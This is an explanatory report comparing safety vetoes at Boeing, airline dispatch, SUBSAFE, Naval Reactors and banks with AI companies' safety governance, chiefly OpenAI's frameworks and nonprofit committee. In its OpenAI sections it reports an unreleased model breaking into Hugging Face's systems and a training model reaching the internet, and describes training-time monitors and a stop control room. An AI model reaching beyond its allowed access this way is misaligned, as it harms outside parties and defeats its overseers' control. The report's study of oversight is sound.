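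In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory near Seattle, wrote to the head of the 737 programme to warn that exhausted employees were bypassing established processes and to recommend pausing production. The two met five weeks later. Pierson recalls saying that the armed forces would stop work in such conditions, and the programme head replying that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

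Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early that August. Muilenburg later said the company had added quality checks in response to his concerns, but confirmed it had not slowed production at the time. House investigators found no evidence that the problems Pierson described caused either MAX crash. His warning more closely matched what went wrong in 2024, when workers did not create a record that would have prompted an inspection.

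### Boeing gets its powers back

The FAA can put pressure on Boeing by limiting how long the company may keep its delegated powers. In 2022 the agency renewed them for three years instead of the usual five because it wanted to see improvements first, according to a letter the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) sent to the FAA. In May 2025 the agency granted another three years. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reports that the FAA had seen improvement in most of the areas it reviewed.

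That September the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The 2020 law was meant to stop this kind of pressure, but one allegation cannot show how common it is.

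The same month, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. This let the FAA check whether Boeing's unit was lenient, since a lenient unit should have found fewer faults than the government's inspectors on similar aircraft. After eight months the findings were comparable, and on 20 July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates for both models.

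The comparison has limits. Both groups inspected aircraft at the end of production, so both could have missed a hidden fault like the missing bolts. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups, and may have been more careful than it will be afterward. The FAA says that it will continue its own inspections and audits, and that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

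It is unclear whether unit members feel less pressure than in 2016, when 39% of those who responded reported it. The FAA based its 2026 decision on production quality and did not announce a newer figure for pressure. Better training and fewer faulty parts could improve quality even if unit members felt as much pressure as before. To find out whether pressure has fallen, someone would have to repeat the 2016 survey and publish the results.

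## Which design features have kept a veto real?

Boeing's unit members can refuse to approve an aircraft, but Boeing sets their pay and assigns their other work. GSK's quality unit had legal backing, but the factory's owner paid its salaries. A veto can be strong in one respect and fail in another. Eight features recur in the vetoes that held, but none prevents all five failures.

### A signature before anything moves

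Requiring a named person's approval before anything can proceed makes that person hard to bypass and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The best measurement of the effect comes from Berg's mortgage study, in which defaults fell by more than half where a risk manager had to approve the loan.

At scheduled US airlines, both the captain and a dispatcher employed by the airline must sign a flight's release. The dispatcher works on the ground, plans the route, fuel and alternative airports, and follows the flight until it lands. The Code of Federal Regulations makes the two jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing the flight, and they may sign only if both believe it will be safe. If either refuses, the aircraft stays at the gate until they agree on another plan, such as more fuel or a later departure.

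The captain and dispatcher still share responsibility once the flight is in the air. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely. The captain may not keep heading for an airport that either of them thinks the flight cannot reach safely, unless the captain sees no safer course. In an emergency, the captain can break the rules as far as safety requires.

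The captain knows the state of the aircraft and crew, while the dispatcher can see the weather along the whole route. Neither works for the other. An impatient manager could look for another captain or dispatcher, but the replacement would need the same qualifications and have to sign under the same condition.

Two people can still make the same mistake. On 1 June 1999 an American Airlines flight crashed while landing in a thunderstorm at Little Rock, Arkansas, killing 11 people. During the flight, the dispatcher had told the crew about a gap between the storms and suggested hurrying to land before the storms reached the airport. US accident investigators mainly blamed the crew for continuing the approach and not making sure the panels that help an aircraft brake had opened. If two people each catch 80% of unsafe flights, 4% get through when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% get through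 when they always make the same mistakes, as many as with one person.

Scheduled airlines have to pay for licensed dispatchers around the clock and accept some delays. But a refusal usually delays a flight by hours rather than losing the airline a year's profit, and competitors gain little from it because all scheduled airlines must follow the same rule. Bouvard and Lee recommend mandatory standards for banks for this reason. Charter airlines can fly without a dispatcher, in which case the second opinion comes from the director of operations, who shares responsibility with the captain but whose job is to keep the aircraft flying.

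### A licence to lose

A dispatcher holds a personal certificate, which the FAA can suspend or revoke. This helps prevent capture, because an employee who signs to please a manager risks losing a livelihood that the manager cannot restore. Europe's Qualified Persons are similarly answerable, as individuals, for drug batches.

The evidence that personal liability works is mostly testimony, like that of the Boeing engineer who remembered colleagues fearing the FAA more than their employer. Penalties also tend to come late, which makes them a weaker threat than a boss who is angry now. In 2017 Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of similar work for three years. US authorities had accused him of failing to close outlets that his staff suspected of fraud. He had left MoneyGram in 2008, nine years before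 the settlement.

Even when liability works, it can make officers refuse too much and discourage good candidates from taking the job. It can also give a company someone convenient to blame for a decision its executives wanted.

### SUBSAFE and the evidence behind a signature

A signature is also worth little if the facts behind it are wrong or missing. The US nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, it had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that were exposed to full sea pressure when it dived. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The navy knew about these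 test results but still let the submarine sail.

A court of inquiry concluded that a joint on the Thresher had failed and flooded the engine room. The cause is still uncertain, and Walsh (2023) lists a faulty reactor design, a defective part and crew error as possibilities. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did Thresher Disaster Court Inquiry Find*, volunteers who studied the inquiry's papers blame a failure to appreciate the danger of diving nearly twice as deep as earlier submarines. Whichever explanation is right, the inspectors had found a serious defect and had no power to keep the ship in port.

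The navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, the same year. The programme covers only keeping water out of the hull and maintaining the systems that let a submarine recover from flooding. It leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to other programmes. SUBSAFE's narrow scope makes the extra work easier for everyone else to accept.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups:

- The programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality, but may choose only from designs that the technical authority has approved.
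- The technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs are acceptable.
- The safety and quality authority runs SUBSAFE, enforces its rules, and can challenge both of the others.

A manager who is running late can't choose a cheaper design that nobody else has approved. The technical authority is also a senior post. Sullivan told Congress that he held it as the navy's deputy commander for ship design (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). According to Leveson, when programme managers complain that the rules will make them miss their goals, the rules prevail.

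Each SUBSAFE certification requires "objective quality evidence", a statement of fact about a product based on observations, measurements or tests that someone can verify. The navy cannot certify even a perfect weld without such evidence. SUBSAFE does not accept estimates of the probability of failure, because they usually cannot be verified. Under this rule, Thiokol's managers would have needed test results showing that the seals worked at 26°F to argue for launching *Challenger*, and they had none.

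Certification covers the submarine's whole life. Whenever workers open a part of the ship that SUBSAFE covers, they must record what they did, sign for it, and collect evidence that they restored the part properly. Boeing's factory had no such record when workers removed a door plug and left out its bolts. Teams of 20 to 30 people audit the work, and about 80% of the auditors come from other SUBSAFE sites. Until 1986 they audited only individual ships. The navy then decided it had become complacent and also began auditing shipyards and its own headquarters every two years.

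Leveson lists 15 US submarines, including *Thresher*, lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, or about one every three years. (Walsh counts 16 before *Thresher*.) The only one lost since then is *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 for reasons nobody has established. It had no SUBSAFE certificate because the navy had postponed the full safety work to get it back to sea.

At the old rate, the navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the 60 years to 2023. Losses had already slowed, with only two from 1950 to 1963. Even at that slower rate, the chance of losing none in 60 years would be about one in 5,000, so luck is very unlikely to explain the record. SUBSAFE may not deserve all the credit, though, because navigation and submarine design also improved, and some of the earlier losses were collisions.

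The submarine *San Francisco* gives more direct evidence. In 2005 it hit an underwater mountain head-on. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged. But the hull did not flood, and the submarine surfaced and returned to port under its own power, which is what SUBSAFE exists to make possible.

The programme also had a serious failure. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, owned by Bradken from 2008, made steel castings for submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness test results for more than 240 batches of steel over 32 years. These batches were about half of what the foundry made for the navy, and the metal went into 30 submarines. A laboratory employee discovered in 2017 that someone had altered the test cards.

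Thomas had faced real personal liability all along, as her 30-month prison sentence shows, and the navy had signed documents for every casting. But verifiable evidence offers protection only if someone checks it, which here would have meant testing samples of the steel independently or comparing the original cards with the reports. The navy has since spent nearly $14 million on assessing the parts, including 50,000 hours of engineering work. Direct access to raw data mainly stops a firm from disabling its veto holder by defunding it, because a veto holder needs information to judge an action.

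### Who can remove the objector?

A veto holder who fears dismissal may stop objecting, which is a form of capture. One remedy is to give control over the veto holder's appointment, pay and removal to someone other than the managers they check. Naval Reactors, the office responsible for every reactor in the US Navy, is an unusually strong example.

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion office and ran it for more than 30 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order to preserve its structure (Reagan Library, 1982). The order gives the director an eight-year term and requires both technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and the president's approval. Only the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy together can end the term early, so a director who angers one of them keeps the job unless the other agrees to the removal.

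The director also reports within two departments. In the navy, the director reports to its most senior officer. In the Department of Energy, the director reports to the Secretary through the head of the nuclear security agency, under the law in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*. The director can also go straight to either department's Secretary, so no single superior can keep an objection from reaching the top. Congress has provided that the order stays in force "until changed by law", as PocketLaw's *Section 2511 Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* records, so a president can't withdraw it alone.

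Directors of Naval Reactors do serve long terms in practice. Frank Caldwell held the post from August 2015 until he handed over to Bill Houston in January 2024, according to *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command* (Randall, 2024). HBOS, by contrast, had three risk directors in about three years, and at least one expected a bigger job. A naval officer who becomes director is nominated for the rank of admiral and so has little further promotion to hope for.

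The protection has gaps. Both Secretaries serve the same president, who could press them to agree. Naval Reactors also develops the reactors and enforces the safety rules for them, a combination that SUBSAFE avoids. In *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman* (2000), Bowman, then its director, described the office as a "single-purpose organization" with total responsibility for nuclear propulsion. This dual role gives the director excellent information, but the director could become attached to the office's own designs.

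Secure tenure doesn't ensure that the director hears everything. In 2014 the navy discovered that sailors who trained reactor operators had been cheating on their qualification tests, probably for years. A long term also gives suppliers more time to win the director over. In 1985 the navy censured Rickover, by then retired, for accepting about $67,000 worth of gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines. Rickover said the gifts had never affected his decisions. The main drawback of secure tenure is that it also protects bad directors.

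Heads of risk at banks have a weaker form of protection. European Union law forbids a bank to remove its head of risk unless the board, in its supervisory role, approves first. US guidelines for large banks call for the board or its risk committee to approve the head of risk's appointment, removal and pay. In 2025 the OCC proposed applying those guidelines only to the very largest banks, so many others would lose that protection. The Basel Committee also wants banks to announce the removal of a head of risk and explain the reasons to their supervisors.

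These rules make it harder for a chief executive to dismiss a critic quietly. But they might not have protected Paul Moore at HBOS, where some directors were among his critics and the FSA knew he was leaving. A bank can also leave the post empty, as Silicon Valley Bank did for most of a year. Better rules would also apply when a bank abolishes the post or leaves it vacant, and would give the supervisor a deadline for interviewing the departing officer.

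### Money from somewhere else

A programme manager who funds the people checking the programme can weaken them by cutting their funding, without ever rejecting an objection. A separate budget prevents this. NASA's technical authorities have had one since the reforms after *Columbia*, and Naval Reactors defends its own budget in public. *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026) presented its request to a Senate subcommittee in April 2026.

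The evidence for separate funding comes mainly from organizations that lacked it. NASA's safety staff before the *Columbia* accident and TD Bank's compliance staff both lacked the resources to examine the risks they were supposed to check.

Separate funding protects a veto function from cuts by the programme it reviews, but not from cuts to the whole organisation, like NASA's in 2025. It also costs more, because two groups of engineers may have to study the same design. An outsider who sets the budget may not know how much work there is to check. Tying the budget to the number of transactions or launches would reduce that problem.

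### Limits that nobody can change on the day

People agree on a stopping rule more easily before they know whose project it will stop. A rule fixed in advance is also harder to rewrite, and the person who invokes it is harder to overrule. The best example is the torcetrapib trial, where Pfizer accepted the monitoring committee's recommendation within a day, though the blinding probably mattered more than any stopping rule.

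A limit gives little protection if the people it restrains can change it. Lehman repeatedly raised a risk limit that it had called binding, and Lawrence Mulloy waived his own constraint on shuttle launches six times. A written limit therefore also needs a rule specifying who may change it, and that person should have no stake in the pending decision. In US drug factories, for example, the quality unit must approve changes to specifications.

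Rules written in advance can also miss a danger that nobody expected. Merck's VIGOR trial had a plan for analysing stomach problems but none for heart problems. A strict rule will also sometimes stop a good drug or a safe launch by chance. If the rule leaves no room for judgment, staff will have more reason to make the figures fit it, as the loan officers did when they altered applications until a computer approved them.

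### Overrules on paper

When a superior must put an overrule in writing, sign it, and send it to someone higher up or outside the organization, the decision is harder to hide and easier to question, though the superior can still go ahead. In 2006, NASA Administrator Michael Griffin had to explain publicly why he was overruling two written objections to a shuttle flight. By contrast, the top officials who approved the *Challenger* launch in 1986 never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

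The night before the 1986 Challenger launch, Joe Kilminster signed Thiokol's recommendation to launch and faxed it to NASA. The fax recorded the company's new position but left out that its engineers still opposed it. To be useful, a record has to contain the objection in the objector's own words, and the person who overruled the objection should not control who receives the record.

An airline captain or dispatcher who breaks a rule to deal with an emergency must send a written report to the FAA within ten days (for the captain, within ten days of returning to home base). They don't need permission beforehand, because requiring it would be dangerous, but they know that someone outside the airline will read their reasons.

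Lawyers may dislike signed records of overruled objections, because they are excellent evidence in a lawsuit. Managers may then discourage staff from writing objections, and cautious employees may write too many to protect themselves. Boeing's experience suggests that objections raised internally may also not reach the regulator. The unit member who questioned repeated MCAS activation raised it inside the company, but nobody had to send his concern to the FAA.

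### A regulator who acts

An outside authority that takes up an internal objection can stop an action that executives have allowed. The FDA eventually did this at GSK's factory in Puerto Rico, where Cheryl Eckard's warnings had failed, but too late for patients who had already taken its tablets.

A regulator can also strengthen a veto without intervening, because executives gain much less from overruling an objector when they expect the regulator to agree with the objection. Pfizer's executives had little reason to resist the committee's advice on torcetrapib, because the FDA was unlikely to approve a drug that raised the death rate.

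Regulators can hear a warning and do little, as the FSA did at HBOS, or side with a firm against their own specialists, as FAA managers did with Boeing. A regulator needs enough expertise to understand an objection and enough political support to act on it, and both are hard to secure. Firms may also start preparing documents for the regulator instead of looking for danger.

### Should a risk officer lead by influence?

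Many risk professionals would argue that a chief risk officer should persuade colleagues rather than hold a veto, because people hide bad news from someone who can block their plans. A veto holder who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for profits may also refuse too much. And business managers may stop worrying about risk once somebody else has to approve it.

Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, make a case for influence. They studied seven organisations, including the Canadian electricity company Hydro One and the toy maker LEGO, where the chief risk officer (CRO) had little formal authority. Hydro One's CRO held workshops throughout the year and met each senior executive twice a year to assess risks, and the company used the results to decide where to spend money. At LEGO, managers discussed possible futures as part of their annual planning. Kaplan and Mikes call this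 kind of CRO "humble" and suggest that adding more senior risk officers to a company's top management could be a mistake.

Too much independence can also make risk managers ineffective. When the chief risk officer of Saxon Bank (a pseudonym) took over, the bank's risk managers were so independent that they were "totally irrelevant", writing criticisms of decisions the business had already made. Someone who keeps that much distance from the business will probably learn of a dangerous product too late to stop it cheaply.

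The loan officers who altered applications and the Boeing employees who played down MCAS are good evidence for the worry about concealment. But people also hide problems from their bosses. The engineers in Repenning and Sterman's case studies did so because they feared punishment, and taking away a risk officer's veto would not remove that fear.

Excess caution appears to be less of a problem, at least for small decisions. The bank in Berg's study expected its risk managers to accept a certain share of mortgage applications. They approved most of those they reviewed, and the bank probably gained from the refusals. The evidence on large decisions is poor because nobody can observe how a vetoed product would have turned out.

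The third worry, about blurred responsibility, is what Pernell, Jung and Dobbin call organisational licensing. SUBSAFE deals with it by keeping the programme manager responsible for the submarine's quality, even though other people decide which designs are acceptable. A bank could likewise charge losses to the trader and the desk even when a risk manager approved the trade.

The case for influence is weakest when a powerful executive disagrees. Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had active support from top management, so their sample was unlikely to include executives who wanted to overrule their risk officers. Roger Boisjoly could not persuade Thiokol's managers before the *Challenger* launch, and Madelyn Antoncic lost the argument at Lehman despite her seat on its risk committee.

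In some of the seven cases, staff could also do more than persuade. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs robotic missions for NASA, the risk staff could approve or veto new projects. The laboratory created this system after losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999, and its chief engineer, Gentry Lee, thought he would not have received the authority without such failures. At Goldman Sachs, the CRO did not make the final decisions, but the firm's controllers, not its traders, had the final say on what assets were worth. So when David Viniar called his meeting about mortgages, the traders could not dispute the losses by choosing more favorable prices.

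Kaplan and Mikes think identifying risks is a smaller problem than responding to them. In the disasters they reviewed, somebody usually had the warning in time, but the organisation did not act on it. Workshops can reveal a warning, but they don't oblige anyone to act.

Their trust in company values also seems misplaced. They praise Merck for putting patients first by withdrawing Vioxx immediately, and they write that the company won all the litigation. But the VIGOR trial had shown more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx four years before the withdrawal, and Merck settled thousands of the lawsuits.

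A CRO seems to need influence and authority for different purposes. The CRO needs colleagues' trust to hear about a dangerous plan while it is still easy to change, and authority to stop the few plans that a determined executive won't change. In the three banks that Kaplan and Mikes studied in most detail, some risk managers worked alongside the business and advised it, while a separate, independent group enforced the rules. Having two groups costs more, and the advisers may come to share the traders' aims, but a trader can ask an adviser a question without risking a refusal.

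### How far can the successes be trusted?

Investigators and management writers study SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors because they are famous for succeeding, so these examples are not a fair sample. Other organisations may have had the same features and failed without attracting much attention. Nobody assigned the features at random, and organisations that adopt one often adopt several, so it's hard to tell how much any single feature contributed.

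Several of the successes also had no commercial rival. The US Navy competed with the Soviet Union, which may be why it wanted *Thresher* to dive so deep, but it had no customers to lose by keeping a submarine in port. Private companies do much of the work under SUBSAFE, which suggests that firms can follow such rules when the customer insists and pays, but doesn't show that they would impose the rules on themselves.

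*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes a similar criticism of research on organisations that seem to have unusually few accidents. Much of that research covers air traffic control, firefighting and peacetime aircraft carriers, where safety is the main goal or the reason the organisation exists. A carrier in peacetime can cancel a training flight in bad weather without serious consequences. Most companies exist to do something other than keep people safe, and the safest choice often costs them sales.

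Airline dispatch is the best of the three main examples on this point, because airlines compete and delays cost them money. But each refusal costs little, and the law holds every scheduled airline to the same rule. None of the three shows a private firm voluntarily keeping a veto that repeatedly cost it a large share of its profits.

The ratings in the table are judgments based on these cases, not measurements. "Strong" means the feature directly blocks the failure when people follow the rule, and "some" means it makes the failure harder to cause or easier to notice.

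| Feature | Bypassed | Defunded | Captured | Overruled | Rule rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing proceeds without a signature | Strong | Some | – | Some | – |
| Appointment, pay and removal outside the business line | – | – | Strong | Some | – |
| Budget not set by the programme checked | – | Strong | Some | – | – |
| Personal licence or legal liability | Some | – | Some | – | – |
| Stopping rules fixed in advance | – | – | Some | Some | Strong, if an outsider must approve changes |
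| Direct access to raw data | Some | Strong, for lack of data | – | – | – |
| Overrules written, signed and sent upward or outside | – | – | – | Some | Some, if it covers waivers |
| A regulator who acts on the objection | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Some |

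## What power do AI companies give their safety teams on paper?

US law requires drug factories to have a quality unit with the power to reject a batch. AI companies mostly write their own rules about who can stop a model. At OpenAI, the internal safety group makes recommendations and the chief executive decides, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can then halt a release.

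### OpenAI's advisers and the person who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

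A release goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model and submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group judges whether the model has reached High or Critical, or asks for more research.
3. For a model at either level, a second report describes how it could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works, and the residual risk.
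4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accepts or rejects the recommendation and accepts any residual risk.

The person who makes the final decision also appoints the group's members and chair and is responsible for funding the work the framework requires. Members serve for one year, and the chief executive or delegate may reappoint them. A member who objects too often could therefore lose the seat within a year without being dismissed.

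The group can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion either. The framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without its participation. This protects the company from a reviewer who stalls. But it also means that leadership can launch without the group and break no rule, even though in most organisations this would count as bypassing it.

The burden of proof looks stricter, because the group should recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it is uncertain, it should ask for more evidence. But the chief executive can release the model without the group's recommendation. Under the framework, the group should also keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which could discourage it from asking for a long delay.

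The group has the final say on a few matters, including whether a borderline model falls under the framework. This power is useful because a model outside the framework needs no review.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company says it will publish its reasoning for major releases but does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders might never learn if the chief executive rejected it.

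Changes to the framework follow the same process. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The person the rules are supposed to restrain can therefore rewrite them, unless the board steps in.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if:

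- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for this clause is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. In Bouvard and Lee's model of racing firms, a firm that keeps checking while its rivals rush can lose the whole market, which explains why a company would want such an exit.

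The conditions still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own to 60% and remain more protective than the rival, but 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The first condition would rule this out only if the increase in risk were meaningful, and OpenAI itself makes that judgment. If several companies each decide that their own added risk is small, the total could still be large.

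Even when this clause is not used, the group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses a release under the framework. The three conditions for adjusting OpenAI's required safeguards are not attached to this ordinary assessment.

### Who can stop a training run?

For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development, but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The chief executive has the final say on what is adequate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra was the first to reach Critical, because of its skill at cyberattacks.

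Working staff gained a more immediate power in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and tests. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

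Doubt is enough to stop the work, which reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The power to stop work is limited, because research staff, who have reason to want the run to continue, share the decision, and OpenAI doesn't specify who may restart the work.

Staff also can't pause what the monitor does not cover. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol undergoes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools.

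Neither power requires anyone to approve a training run before it continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closer to that by arguing that a company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in other dangerous industries, which is a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. But OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

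In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The move to internal use matters because it gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and staff messages. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the nonprofit's committee oversees them.

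OpenAI has also built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop happens in the shared computing system, so it works even if researchers haven't built an off switch into their own programs. If the control room fails, the output of the most advanced models stops too. This speed helps only after somebody decides to give the order. 日本時事新聞 also reports that in September, monitors noticed within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours.

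### The committee that can halt a release

The strongest veto at OpenAI belongs to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel led by computer scientist Zico Kolter. Its powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected to the change, and each obtained commitments before it went ahead.

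OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets all the company's own thresholds. Unlike Boeing's unit members, it can therefore act on a danger that no rule covers.

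The agreement also requires the company's board to consider only the mission on safety and security matters and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This gives directors a legal answer to an investor who complains about an expensive delay, though it does not remove commercial pressure.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments about OpenAI's safety committee. The committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A chief executive who defied the committee would therefore answer to directors whom the nonprofit can remove.

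The two boards may still overlap. Delaware required only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, would not serve on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so his appointment fits that requirement. A director who sits on both boards may find it awkward to halt a product after hearing how much the company needs it. The California agreement addresses this by requiring annual training on directors' duties, which seems a weak remedy.

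The committee's access to information is better protected than the Safety Advisory Group's independence. The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the directors regularly see. Much of that material will come from managers who want to launch. But the company must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could in principle use this access to have its own tests run, though the agreement doesn't require it to have its own testing staff.

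The agreement does not define an "effective approval right". It could mean that the company needs the committee's approval before every important release, or that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a training run. The power to halt refers specifically to releases, and the agreement does not expressly mention stopping training, but the committee also oversees model development, and the framework lets the board reverse management's decisions.

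Outsiders have some power to enforce this. California's attorney general can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The nonprofit must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the notice requirement does not include a right to refuse the change. The committee seems to have used its power at least occasionally, since Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that Kolter testified in court that the committee had delayed releases.

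The table combines the framework with these later documents.

| Action at OpenAI | Who can object or pause | Who decides in the company | What the nonprofit can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity during training | Safety, security and research teams, who should pause it if unsure | Chief executive or delegate | Its board may reverse the decision |
| Moving a model to internal use | The Safety Advisory Group, if it reviews the move | Chief executive or delegate | Its board may reverse the decision |
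| Releasing a model | The Safety Advisory Group, by recommendation | Chief executive or delegate | Its safety committee can halt the release |
| Changing the *Preparedness Framework* | The Safety Advisory Group, by recommendation | Chief executive or delegate | Its board may reverse the decision |

### Which part of OpenAI answers to the law?

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. It uses a much lower threshold for serious harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards.

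The document makes a US subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European rules, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue. But the document gives the Irish board no stated right to block a model. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who approves a release, and there the chief executive or a delegate still decides.

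Seven people or groups, including the Safety Advisory Group and the general counsel, may propose changes to this second document. OpenAI's lawyers run the process and present material changes to the nonprofit's safety committee and the Irish board for oversight. OpenAI publishes the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, so outsiders might not see them until after they take effect.

### How other companies divide the decision

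*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. It finds common features such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting a release. The companies differ more in who applies those conditions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the job to a named officer. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. If they decided to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. This gave the officer decision-making power that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. Staff could report violations anonymously to the officer and could take reports about the officer to the board.

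The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is the right to choose a majority of the company's directors. The 2025 policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the rules, but did not let the trust block a particular model.

The frameworks that four other companies published in 2025 left the decision with management:

- **Google DeepMind** relied on internal councils. A model that reached a critical level of ability could go out only after the appropriate body found the case for its safety adequate.
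- **Microsoft** gave the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, after staff made a recommendation.
- **Meta** had a leadership team approve a release or require more work, after specialists had reviewed the remaining risk.
- **xAI** planned to name an owner for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

An owner or council of this kind can make clear who is responsible, but it is still part of the organisation that wants to release the model. None of these four documents gave an outside body a veto like the one OpenAI's nonprofit holds.

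### How good are the frameworks?

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. Its researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. The governance criteria include having an executive risk officer and a committee that advises management on risk.

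The companies' total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices. Almost none set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the abilities that would make them pause development. Without such limits, a risk officer has no agreed threshold to cite in a dispute.

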